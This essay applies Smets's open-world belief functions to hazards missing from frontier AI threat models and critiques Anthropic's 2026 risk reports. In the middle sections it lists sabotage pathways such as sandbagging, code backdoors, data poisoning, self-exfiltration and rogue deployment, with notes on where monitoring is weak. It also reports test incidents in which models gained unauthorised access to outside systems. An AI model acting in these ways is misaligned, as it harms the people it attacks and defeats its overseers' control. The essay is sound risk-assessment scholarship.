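# Open-world belief functions and the probability of unlisted hazards in frontier AI threat models

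## Listed hazards, missing outcomes and belief functions

A belief function is a mathematical way to record how strongly evidence supports each possible answer to a question. It resembles a probability distribution, but it can assign support to a group of answers without dividing that support among them. From the late 1980s, Philippe Smets of the Université Libre de Bruxelles developed a version called the transferable belief model, in which some support can go to none of the listed answers. Smets used the term "open-world assumption" for accepting that the true answer may be missing from the list.

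Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, assess catastrophic risk by listing ways a model could lead to disaster and then examining whether the model makes any of them feasible. Hazards that nobody listed go unexamined. Smets's model offers one way to set some belief aside for such hazards, but as far as the published record shows, no frontier developer has used it in a threat model, so this application is a proposal. The nearest existing work concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers using Dempster–Shafer theory, the family to which Smets's model belongs, to measure confidence in such an argument, partly because the theory separates uncertainty from disbelief. How far to trust an argument's claims is a separate problem from how to account for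 hazards its writers never thought of.

### How a threat model becomes a list

A threat model describes how an AI system could lead to a specified harm, usually by listing pathways to it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) traces threat modeling to cybersecurity and national security, and treats mapping the pathways from model to severe outcome as the central step.

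Developers tend to start from the outcomes and work backwards. One framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), begins with "a set of catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" and then maps the causal pathways that could produce them. It provides for further rounds of threat modelling, but these add scenarios leading to outcomes already on the list rather than new outcomes. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has three areas of catastrophic risk (chemical and biological, cybersecurity, and loss of control), with specific outcomes and threat scenarios under each. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* derives its capability thresholds from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, and any such list is limited to what is foreseeable.

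Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the same hazards recur in them: biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication, and automated AI research. This overlap is some evidence that these hazards belong on the list, but much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because companies that consult similar experts and read one another's policies will probably miss similar hazards.

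An unlisted hazard is a route to catastrophe that is missing from the analysts' list. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a "set of triplets", each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. It extends the definition to deal with completeness, because the set contains only the scenarios that somebody wrote into it. El-Mahassni's *A Protocol for Selecting a Rule of Combination* describes sensors that identify cyberattacks by comparing them with a library of known types. If the operators treat an incomplete library as complete, the system may misidentify a new attack as a known type.

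### Two meanings of "no catastrophe"

Suppose the analysts want numbers. They first need a frame, the set of mutually exclusive outcomes over which they will state their beliefs, usually written Ω (Shafer's term is "frame of discernment"). An invented example will serve throughout. A developer is considering the release of a model, and its analysts distinguish four outcomes for the first year:

- N, no catastrophe
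- B, a catastrophe through biological misuse
- C, a catastrophe through a cyberattack
- S, a catastrophe through sabotage by a misaligned model, that is, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend

A misaligned model could commit its sabotage through a cyberattack. To keep the outcomes from overlapping, we assume that the analysts classify the year by its first catastrophe, if there is one, and by the main cause of that catastrophe. This step is easy to skip. Skau, Bowers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals*, a practitioner's guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, that even "rain, snow or hail" is not a proper frame until it has separate entries for mixtures.

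Ordinary probability obeys two conditions, which Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, a paper from 1993 with a later online date, states in the standard way. The whole frame has probability one, P(Ω) = 1. And probabilities add: if A and B do not overlap, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). The four outcomes do not overlap and together they make up the frame, so

P(N) + P(B) + P(C) + P(S) = 1.

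Suppose the analysts study the three catastrophes and assign 0.01 to B, 0.02 to C and 0.01 to S. The equation then gives the remaining 0.96 to N, although nobody has gathered evidence for that number. Its meaning depends on a phrase that the analysts may never have defined.

Thousands of AI trading agents, none of them misaligned or under attack, could together set off a financial collapse, a disaster that is not on the list. If N means "none of the listed catastrophes", this collapse falls under N. The list is then logically exhaustive, since every possible year either contains one of the three catastrophes or does not, and the probabilities are coherent. But the 0.96 assigned to N covers the financial collapse as well as the years in which nothing bad happens, and a board that reads "no catastrophe: 96%" will count all of it as safe.

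If N means "no catastrophe of any kind", the financial collapse is not N, B, C or S, so the frame is missing an outcome. By requiring the four numbers to sum to one, the analysts have given all unlisted catastrophes a combined probability of zero, which few of them would defend.

An analyst can estimate 0.96 as the probability of "none of the three", and a reader can use the same number as the probability of "nothing terrible". No arithmetic check will catch the substitution. One repair within ordinary probability is to add a catch-all, a fifth outcome called "some other catastrophe" with its own probability. Smets's repair keeps the list at four outcomes and changes the rules about what belief can be assigned to. It requires N to mean no catastrophe of any kind, so N has that meaning from here on.

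### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass function, written m, divides one unit of belief among the subsets of the frame. A frame of four outcomes has sixteen subsets, counting the whole frame and the empty set ∅, and the masses on all sixteen sum to one:

Σ m(A) = 1, over all A ⊆ Ω.

The number m(A) is the part of the belief that supports A but, for lack of information, cannot be assigned to anything narrower. Skau and colleagues give the example of a meteorologist who puts 0.5 on rain, 0.2 on "rain or snow", and 0.3 on the whole frame of rain, snow and hail. A probability distribution would have to split the 0.2 between rain and snow. The mass function keeps the 0.2 on "rain or snow" until evidence justifies moving it to a narrower set, and this move is the "transfer" in the name of Smets's model.

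Two summary figures follow from the masses. The belief in A adds up everything that supports A outright:

bel(A) = Σ m(X), over all non-empty X ⊆ A.

The plausibility of A adds up everything that could still come to support A:

pl(A) = Σ m(X), over all X with X ∩ A ≠ ∅.

Mass on "rain or snow" counts towards the plausibility of rain, because later evidence might move it to "rain", but not towards the belief in rain.

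Mass on the whole frame is ignorance mass, meaning that the answer is on the list but the evidence does not favour any entry. In the extreme case, m(Ω) = 1 and every smaller set has a belief of zero. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, argues that no probability distribution can express this state. Three sheets of paper, labelled A, B and C, each carry a proposition. You know that exactly one proposition is true, but you have not read any of them. By symmetry, you should believe each to the same degree, α. You also have no reason to believe "A or B" more or less than C, so your belief in "A or B" should be α too. But belief in "A or B" must be at least the sum of the separate beliefs, 2α. Hence α ≥ 2α, so α must be zero. A probability distribution that gave each sheet one third would give "A or B" two thirds, favouring it over C merely because it covers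 two sheets. A defender of probability can reply that two chances out of three are better than one. The argument depends on taking belief to measure justified support, as Smets does, instead of readiness to bet.

### Closed and open worlds

Mass on the empty set supports no listed outcome. Glenn Shafer, who turned earlier statistical work by Arthur Dempster into a general theory of evidence, ruled it out. In Shafer's 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, m(∅) = 0 is part of the definition, and it follows that bel(Ω) = 1: the analyst is certain that the truth lies somewhere in the frame. This is the closed world. Smets dropped the requirement. In the transferable belief model m(∅) can be positive, and

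bel(Ω) = pl(Ω) = 1 − m(∅).

The difference matters in practice when evidence eliminates outcomes. *About Updating* (Smets, 2013), a 1991 conference paper whose online copy is dated 2013, distinguishes "the answer is not among the others" from "the answer is in A". The two statements are equivalent in a closed world, but the second is much stronger in an open one. Suppose a catastrophe follows the release of the invented model, and investigators rule out biological misuse and cyberattack. With a closed frame, they must conclude that the model sabotaged something. With an open frame, sabotage (S) is the only listed hazard left, but the cause may be unlisted.

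Smets also explained why a frame can omit possibilities. In *The Nature of the unnormalized Beliefs encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2013; originally 1992), the frame can be a list of the possibilities that a particular person can conceive of at a particular time. The person cannot state a belief about any one of the missing possibilities, having never thought of it. By using the list at all, the person assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the truth is on it. Positive mass on the empty set then corresponds to the belief that would have gone to the missing possibilities. This passage fits unlisted hazards best, but it takes up little of the paper, whose main conclusion is that m(∅) measures contradiction within the evidence. Both readings are still in use. *A Distance Measure for Random Permutation Set* (2025) attributes non-zero mass on the empty set to "conflict or the open-world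 assumption". Which reading is right depends largely on how the mass got there, as Lotfi Zadeh's example of two disagreeing doctors will show.

### The running example in numbers

Suppose the analysts of the invented model assign the following masses. The figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy and do not describe any real system.

| Set | Mass | What the mass supports |
|---|---|---|
| {N} | 0.90 | no catastrophe of any kind |
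| {B} | 0.01 | biological misuse |
| {C} | 0.02 | cyberattack |
| {S} | 0.01 | sabotage by a misaligned model |
| Ω = {N, B, C, S} | 0.04 | one of these four, with no indication which |
| ∅ | 0.02 | none of these four |

The belief in a listed catastrophe is the mass that lies wholly inside {B, C, S}:

bel({B, C, S}) = 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.04.

Its plausibility also takes in the ignorance mass, since the whole frame overlaps {B, C, S}:

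pl({B, C, S}) = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

And the belief that the truth is on the list at all is

bel(Ω) = 0.90 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.98.

"No catastrophe" has a belief of 0.90 and a plausibility of 0.94. When the analysts could use only probabilities, they gave it a probability of 0.96 by subtraction.

Skau and colleagues describe belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds on a probability. On that reading, the real probability of a listed catastrophe lies between 0.04 and 0.08. Smets (2013), in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, first presented in 1990, strongly rejects this reading because the transferable belief model does not assume that a hidden probability exists. On Smets's terms, 0.04 is the support that the evidence now gives to a listed catastrophe, and 0.08 is the most it could come to give as further outcomes are ruled out.

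The formulas for belief and plausibility both leave out the 0.02 on the empty set. An analyst who reports only those two values for each catastrophe therefore drops the reserve (the belief deliberately set aside for unlisted hazards) without noticing. The reserve shows up only as the difference between bel(Ω) and one. The definitions don't determine its size, so the analysts need some other basis for choosing 0.02.

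### "One of these" and "none of these"

The 0.04 on the frame and the 0.02 on the empty set both represent doubt, and in conversation people might say "we can't be sure" for either. A voting example in Smets's *About Updating* shows the difference. On Monday a hundred voters each name the candidates they are still choosing between. That night candidates *a* and *b* die in a car accident. Fifteen voters are left with only *c*, fifty will choose between *c* and *d*, and twenty-two between *d* and *e*. The other thirteen had considered only *a* and *b*, and because voting is compulsory, they cast blank ballots.

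The fifty voters who waver between *c* and *d* are like mass on a set with several members. They will vote for someone on the ballot, and a pollster with more information could say for whom. The thirteen blank ballots are like mass on the empty set, and more information about *c*, *d* and *e* will never turn them into votes for any of the three. In the invented threat model, better evaluations of the listed dangers could move the 0.04 to N, B, C or S. They would not by themselves show that the 0.02 was unnecessary, because a test for biological misuse does not test for something nobody has named. The "perhaps" in "perhaps none of these" is there because the mass is 0.02, not 1.

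Smets then changes the election rules so that abstainers stay at home and officials report percentages of the votes cast. The guaranteed share for *c* and *d* together rises from 65% to 65/87, about 75%, although no voter has changed their mind. This is normalisation, which divides by 1 − m(∅) so that the belief on listed outcomes sums to one. In the running example the divisor is 0.98, and the mass on N rises from 0.90 to about 0.918. Normalisation therefore brings back the problem with the additive list, since about 92% of the 0.02 that the analysts had set aside for unlisted catastrophes ends up on "no catastrophe".

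An analyst might also think "it could be anything, on the list or off it", which fits neither the frame nor the empty set. Skau and colleagues build a notation for this. They keep Shafer's rule that m(∅) = 0 and mark every set as open or closed, so that mass can go to "anything except snow" or to "absolutely anything", including unknown kinds of weather. Their meteorologist's 0.3 can then mean "anything at all" instead of "rain, snow or hail". Many people who worry about unlisted hazards probably mean something closer to this than to "none of the above".

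### Two questions about the reserve

Leaving no reserve for unlisted hazards amounts to claiming that the list is complete, which few analysts would say openly. But a reserve doesn't correspond to any particular scenario, so engineers can't design a safeguard specifically against it, and a developer could set it at whatever level supports the decision it already prefers.

Even if there should be a reserve, Wilson thought the empty set was the wrong place for it. An analyst who doubts that the frame is exhaustive can make it so by adding one element that is true exactly when all the others are false, so Wilson called Smets's open frames "unnecessary". The symbol is also confusing, because in ordinary set theory the empty set stands for a contradiction, and a financial collapse is not a contradiction. *Generalized Evidence Theory* (2014) stipulates that its ∅ is not the common empty set but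 stands for whatever lies outside the frame, which is close to Wilson's extra element. Smets's version has the advantage that analysts need not treat the unknown as one more outcome alongside the known ones. Its disadvantage is that the beliefs on the list then sum to 0.98, so they are no longer probabilities. When a decision is due, Smets converts them into an ordinary distribution, the pignistic probability, so that the resulting bets are coherent, meaning that no set of them guarantees a loss. The case for putting the 0.02 on the empty set depends largely on whether it still has any influence after that conversion.

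## How Anthropic's 2026 risk reports treat pathways outside their list

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes assessments of the catastrophic risks from its own systems. In 2026 it twice addressed the possibility that its list of pathways was incomplete. It relied mainly on the argument that the listed pathways are representative, so safeguards against them would also work against most others. It did not use belief functions or quantify what the list might omit.

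### Eight ways to sabotage

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four categories of catastrophic risk: sabotage by AI models, automated research and development, the production of existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the production of novel kinds. It addresses completeness most directly under sabotage, which it defines as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The analysis centres on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and examines eight pathways. For each pathway, Anthropic rates how much protection it gets from monitoring and from evidence that the model is not inclined to behave this way.

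| Pathway | What the model would do | Lack of inclination | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | do safety research deliberately badly, in many small ways | strong | weak |
| Targeted sabotage | corrupt a few important pieces of safety research | moderate | moderate |
| Code backdoors | leave weaknesses in software for later models to use | moderate | moderate |
| Poisoned training data | pass misaligned goals on to successor models | strong | moderate |
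| Self-exfiltration | copy a model to an outside server and run it there | moderate | moderate |
| Rogue internal deployment | run without oversight on Anthropic's own computers | moderate | weak |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | undermine research at other companies that use Claude | moderate | moderate |
| Sabotage of government decisions | skew the information that reaches officials | strong | weak |

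Each of the eight pathways is an intermediate event that could make a catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects nearly all the catastrophic risk in this category to pass through one of them or through something similar that the same safeguards would address. It calls the eight "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance against catastrophic risk overall. It rated that risk "very low but not negligible".

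Section 2.6.9 of the report is a single paragraph on pathways outside its list of eight. In it, Anthropic writes that many other avenues exist and that it does not consider the space of such risks deeply understood. Anthropic declines to argue that its taxonomy is sufficient and makes the narrower claim that the eight pathways, plus others that involve similar risk factors and respond to similar mitigations, "collectively cover the vast majority of relevant risk".

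Relying on existing mitigations is a reasonable way to deal with unlisted pathways. A model with no inclination to do harm will not do it through a pathway outside the listed eight either, and people who check its work for one kind of sabotage may notice another. This approach covers any pathway the mitigations would stop, even if nobody has thought of it. But Anthropic gives no separate argument that those the mitigations would not stop carry little risk.

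It also matters whether "the vast majority" means risk before or after mitigation, because the better a developer handles the pathways on its list, the larger the share of the remaining risk that lies outside it. In an invented example, 95 units of expected harm come from the listed pathways and similar ones, and 5 units come from pathways of a quite different kind. If safeguards remove 99% of the 95 units and none of the 5, the residual risk is 0.95 + 5 = 5.95 units. The total has fallen by 94%, but the unfamiliar pathways now make up about 84% of what remains.

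The argument from shared safeguards has another weakness. If the evidence about the model's inclinations turned out to be wrong, the case against both the listed and the unlisted pathways would weaken. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of dependence for the listed pathways. Its findings about training, alignment, capabilities and safeguards each support the case against most of the eight, and it says that a substantial change in any one of them could raise the risk substantially.

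Whether belief in a missing sabotage pathway belongs on the empty set depends on how finely the analysts divide the frame. In the invented example with outcomes N, B, C and S, all eight pathways lead to S, and so would a ninth that the analysts had missed. They would have underestimated S, but the true outcome would still be on their list, so m(∅) could stay at zero. If they had built the frame from the pathways themselves, with one outcome for each, belief in a catastrophe by the ninth route would belong on the empty set, making m(∅) positive. Anthropic's eight pathways would need revision before they could serve as a frame, because they overlap. For example, a backdoor in the code could help a later model set up a rogue deployment.

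### How a threat gets onto the list

An appendix to the February report sets out how Anthropic chooses the threat models that it gives priority. It looks for:

- a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood
- a clear role for AI, beyond the risk that other technologies and background conditions already create
- scenarios that survive a comparison with history, with lower priority for kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern
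- some additional features, such as whether work on this threat would help with others, and whether early warning signs would be hard to get

These criteria apply only to threats that someone has already described, so they help to rank candidates but not to find new ones. The comparison with history also counts against novel hazards, because they have no record. Anthropic makes an exception where there are specific reasons to expect AI to break the historical pattern, but that helps only if someone has already thought of the reason. The point about early warning is a reason to give novel hazards more weight, since a developer is unlikely to be watching for signs of a hazard it has never described.

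Anthropic does not present the result as a complete list of AI's dangers. In the appendix, it mentions its research on child safety, the labour market, cyberattacks and other topics, and explains that focusing on a few catastrophic risks should produce better safeguards than spreading the effort over many.

### The August report gives unlisted pathways their own term

Anthropic published its next full report on 14 August 2026. It covers the situation up to 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal system called Model 2. The report now has three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The eight pathways appear again under the first, with slightly different names, this time as part of a formal breakdown of the risk.

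Write H for the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned computations in these models, after mitigation. Anthropic divides it into three parts, which can be written as

H = L + U + E.

L is the expected harm from misalignment that arises by itself and acts through one of the eight pathways. U is the harm from misalignment that arises by itself and acts in some other way. E is the harm from misalignment that a human or AI deliberately engineered. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the basic equation of risk with expected harm an accounting identity that is true but not obviously useful. The equation does improve on the February version in one way, because U serves as a kind of catch-all that gives unlisted pathways an explicit entry in the sum.

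Most of the argument concerns L. Anthropic splits L into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, and from unknown misalignment confined to particular contexts. It then factors each of these into a probability, the expected harm if the misalignment occurs, and the fraction of that harm that mitigation would fail to prevent. Anthropic does not break U down this way. It bases U's low value on the seventh of eight main claims, "Threat modeling is sufficient", which sounds close to what it had declined to argue in February.

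Anthropic supports that claim only briefly, saying that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could come up with. For each pathway, it believes it has a strong case either that the pathway is unlikely or that the company would detect and stop the attempt before it did catastrophic harm. This is evidence about L and about the effort that went into the list. To reach a low U, Anthropic also has to assume either that careful people would have thought of most of the pathways that matter, or that safeguards against the listed pathways would also stop unlisted ones.

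Anthropic's own earlier lists give the first assumption only modest support. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made a trial version of the argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which had nine representative pathways, and revised their threat models after drafting and review. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people, and reports that studying real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. In February 2026 Anthropic listed eight pathways. In April it listed six for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a section on others, and in August it listed eight again. Some of these changes probably reflect grouping or scope (the April list seems to leave out the two pathways that concern other organisations), but a list that changed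 after drafting and review could well change again.

Mowshowitz disputes the second assumption. He considers the eight pathways a decent list of things that could go wrong, but denies that ruling them out rules out everything else. They would be representative only if they were a "held out test set", a machine learning term for examples that developers keep out of training. Developers do this because a system's score on examples it has already seen is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. Anthropic thought about these eight pathways while working out how to deal with them, so success against them may not carry over to unlisted pathways.

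I think the objection is right about safeguards designed for a single pathway, such as the checks on training data. It has less force against evidence that does not depend on any pathway, such as limits on what a model can do, and most of Anthropic's case in February rested on such evidence. The company could also test the assumption by having one team write new pathways without knowing the defences and another judge how many the defences would stop.

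### What outside reviewers looked at

The 2025 pilot had two reviews, one internal and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Both agreed with the pilot's assessment of the overall level of risk but doubted some of the arguments for it. METR also reviewed the sabotage argument for Opus 4.6. Its review restates the eight pathways and notes that the report is not meant to cover other possible negative impacts of frontier AI. When METR reviewed the February section on automated research, it wrote a second version to allow for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Reviews like these can strengthen the case against each listed pathway, but they do less to show that the list is complete unless somebody asks the reviewers to look for missing pathways.

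Nobody had requested an external review in August. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to request one but had not used it, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also reported. The most detailed outside criticism of the seventh claim therefore came from a blogger working from the published text.

### Hazards that fall outside every term

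U covers only harm from misalignment, so it cannot stand for everything that the list omits. In February, Anthropic's description of the sabotage threat included models that "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", so harm from a model that inadvertently ruined safety research would have counted. The April and August assessments excluded "honest mistakes". A catastrophe caused by a careless but well-meaning model therefore no longer falls under any of the three terms.

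The same goes for the financial collapse imagined earlier, since none of its trading agents is misaligned. Anthropic in effect has two lists, one of threat models and one of pathways within a threat model. U is an entry for pathways missing from the second list. The first list has no such entry, so even a perfect estimate of U would give no information about a missing threat model.

Cyberattacks are the most obvious omission at that level, since other developers' policies cover them. Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but finds it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the core threat models. Events during the summer make the omission look odder.

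### The 2026 incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of its own tests, for which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In all these tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure the models' capabilities.

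OpenAI describes similar trouble with security exercises, run by its testing partner Irregular, that were supposed to be isolated from the internet but were not. OpenAI's models had also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

I don't think Anthropic's list, read literally, included these events. The February definition of sabotage concerns a model that abuses its position inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation. In these incidents, the models attacked outsiders who had never given them access. They were not corrupting safety research or planting weaknesses for a successor, and nothing in the accounts suggests that they copied themselves to an outside server. The pathway about other AI developers comes closest to the Hugging Face case, but it describes a model that undermines research at a company that uses it.

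Anthropic could fairly reply that its list covers pathways to catastrophe, not every kind of misconduct, and that none of these incidents came near a catastrophe. The incidents may also fall under "other pathways that deal with similar risk factors", since a model that breaks into a stranger's computer shows a willingness to act without permission, which matters for all eight listed pathways. The behaviour is therefore evidence about those pathways even though it was not listed itself.

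It is harder to say whether "similar mitigations" would have dealt with such behaviour. The February analysis concentrates on internal use, which differs greatly from use on an outside evaluator's systems, and Anthropic acknowledged then that it had much less ability to monitor its models at third parties. Mowshowitz points out that the company discovered the access in its own case only through a later review, prompted by the events at OpenAI. This counts against an argument that relies on noticing trouble early. But it is one case under unusual conditions, with safeguards deliberately off, so it does not show that the company would miss a serious attempt in ordinary use.

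Mowshowitz draws a further lesson from the Hugging Face case, where much of the damage, including damage to OpenAI's training process, was incidental to whatever the models were trying to do. Anthropic's pathways mostly describe a model that intends to undermine something. If incidental damage is more common than intended damage, an analysis organised around intent will tend to miss it, and excluding honest mistakes makes this worse.

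### What moved the rating

The August report raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web and Mowshowitz both quote the company as also writing that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. By Anthropic's own reasoning, the risk from the listed pathways was still very low, but it chose the higher rating out of caution because it had become less certain. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the British incident when the report came out.

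So Anthropic raised the rating without identifying a new pathway or concluding that its case had failed, because it had seen something surprising and trusted its whole argument a little less. That seems sensible, and the increase works like a small reserve, but the word "low" does not show what the extra risk is for.

Analysts using belief functions would have to decide where to move mass after the incidents. Some should move from the specific outcomes to the whole frame if the incidents made them less sure which listed outcome to expect, and to the empty set if the incidents made them doubt that the list was complete. There were grounds for both, because the models were more willing to act without permission than Anthropic had thought, which bears on the listed pathways, and they did so in a way that no pathway described. Analysts using ordinary probability could also separate the two, by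 raising L for the first reason and U for the second.

The labels are a problem even without the incidents. None of the three terms can be negative, so H is at least as large as the largest of them. Anthropic's claims put L at "very low" and both U and E at "low". If the labels are taken literally, H could never have been "very low", a point that Mowshowitz makes about engineered misalignment. They would also imply that Anthropic expects more harm from pathways outside its list than from the eight on it. Anthropic probably does not mean that, and "low" for U and E may just mean "no more than low", but a reader cannot tell without definitions of the labels.

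### Other promises to look beyond the list

Anthropic used to set itself a harder standard. Under the version of its safety policy that took effect in October 2024, it was supposed to make a compelling case that no threat model outside its evaluations carried substantial risk. Such a direct claim of completeness is very hard to establish, because the evidence would have to cover threats that nobody has described. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic says the policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" and should stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. The remark is mainly about legal requirements that the policy does not try to meet, so it is not an admission that the list of threats has gaps.

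In its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI committed to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that it had not yet recognised. This is easier to keep than a promise of completeness, because a company can search without being able to show that it has found everything. In its 2026 account of the testing incidents, OpenAI concentrates on making test environments more secure and says that the safety systems around models have to advance along with the models' capabilities. That should help with a hazard that has already appeared. The account has a narrow purpose, though, and gives little indication of whether the wider search continues.

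The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess a short list of specified risks and to follow a process for identifying others. They must look for other risks whether or not anyone claims the list is complete.

Most companies' frameworks appear to include almost nothing about such a search. SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades developers on risk management, scored them between 0 and 10% for identifying unknown risks. It looks for open-ended testing, in which people explore a model without a fixed list of dangers. The scores measure only what companies have put in writing, and some may do more in practice.

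### Numbers for what nobody has listed

Three authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, want developers to state their risk estimates as numbers and to include unknown unknowns in them. If Anthropic's August report had given a number for each term, readers could have seen whether U was larger than L, whether the summer's incidents had changed U, and whether the total was below a limit fixed in advance. Numbers would also let readers compare one report with the next, which is hard with verbal ratings because a rise from "very low" to "low" might mean that the risk doubled or that it grew a hundredfold.

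The best argument against such numbers is that nobody knows how to produce a good one. An estimate of U would be mostly judgment, but readers might mistake it for a measurement. Specialists may disagree even about threats they can describe. In its discussion of automated research, for example, Anthropic says it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. A short list gives engineers something to work on, and the safeguards they build for eight pathways may protect against a ninth, which a figure for U could not do. Anthropic can also revise the list every few months as it learns more.

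I find this defence persuasive about how to spend effort on safety, but less so as a reason to publish no numbers. Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage when it chooses its threat models, so it already uses uncertain numbers where it finds them helpful. It could publish a wide range for U and explain how it estimated that range.

The gap matters most when Anthropic decides whether to continue developing and deploying AI. In February, the company wrote that the risks were low for each of its priority threat models and that, given this, continuing passed a societal cost-benefit test. As stated, the test counts the priority threats as potential harms. If nothing is added for hazards outside those threat models, the decision is the same as if their expected harm were zero.

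## Zadeh's two doctors and the meaning of mass on the empty set

In most published examples, mass reaches the empty set because analysts combine pieces of evidence that disagree, not because anyone set it aside for a missing outcome. This happens even if nobody doubts that the list of outcomes is complete. The best-known example is a medical one that Lotfi Zadeh, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic, proposed in 1979.

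### Certain of a tumour

Two doctors examine a patient and agree that the illness is meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first doctor gives meningitis 0.99 and tumour 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and tumour 0.01. Each gives zero to the illness the other favours.

To combine two mass functions, take one set from each, multiply their masses, and assign the product to whatever the two sets have in common. Repeat this for every pair and add up the products:

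m₁₂(A) = Σ m₁(X) m₂(Y), over all X and Y with X ∩ Y = A.

The doctors' opinions give four pairs.

| First doctor | Second doctor | Product | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| meningitis, 0.99 | concussion, 0.99 | 0.9801 | nothing (∅) |
| meningitis, 0.99 | tumour, 0.01 | 0.0099 | nothing (∅) |
| tumour, 0.01 | concussion, 0.99 | 0.0099 | nothing (∅) |
| tumour, 0.01 | tumour, 0.01 | 0.0001 | tumour |

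Smets's rule stops here, with 0.0001 on tumour and 0.9999 on the empty set. Dempster's rule then normalises by dividing by 0.0001, which gives tumour a mass of 1. A tumour is now certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

The answer follows from the premises. If the list is complete and both doctors are entirely reliable, the first has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, so only a tumour is left. A simple Bayesian calculation that starts from even odds and multiplies the same figures gives the same result. Zadeh blamed the division that normalises the result. Zadeh and Ralescu call the validity of normalisation "open to question", particularly for probability distributions, in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013), a paper from the 1980s with a later online date. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) still blames normalisation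 and proposes replacing the theory altogether.

Others blame the premises. According to *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, most explanations in the literature blame either the closed list or unreliable sources. The Los Alamos guide by Skau and colleagues adds that the outcomes may not be mutually exclusive, and a patient could have both meningitis and a concussion.

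If each doctor is 99% reliable, the usual adjustment, called discounting, moves 1% of each doctor's belief to the whole frame. Dempster's rule then gives about 0.49 to meningitis, 0.49 to concussion and only 0.015 to tumour. This very small discount removes most of the problem, although Skau and colleagues write that discounting reduces it without fully resolving it. If at least one doctor is right but nobody knows which, analysts can use the disjunctive rule, which assigns each product of the doctors' masses to the union of the two sets instead of their overlap. R Project's *Zadeh Example* applies this rule to the two doctors and gets 0.9801 for "meningitis or concussion", which is probably what most people would have said.

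The 0.9999 may arise because the doctors are overconfident, because the patient has two illnesses at once, or because the illness is one that neither doctor considered. Only the last explanation resembles an unlisted hazard, and we can't distinguish it from the other two using the number alone.

### When evidence rules an outcome out

Analysts also need a rule for learning that something is impossible. Let A be the listed outcomes that are still possible and Ā the listed outcomes that the new evidence excludes. Under Smets's conditioning rule, the mass on any set moves to the part of that set that lies inside A. For every non-empty B inside A, the new mass is

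m_A(B) = Σ m(B ∪ X), over all X ⊆ Ā.

Mass that lay wholly inside Ā has nowhere to go on the list, so it moves to the empty set:

m_A(∅) = m(∅) + bel(Ā).

This is the combination rule again, with a second source that puts all its mass on A.

Suppose that in the running example a catastrophe happens and nobody yet knows the cause. N (no catastrophe) is now impossible. The 0.04 on the whole frame moves to {B, C, S}, and the three specific masses, which total 0.04, stay where they are. The 0.90 on N moves to the empty set, raising the mass there from the reserve of 0.02 to 0.92.

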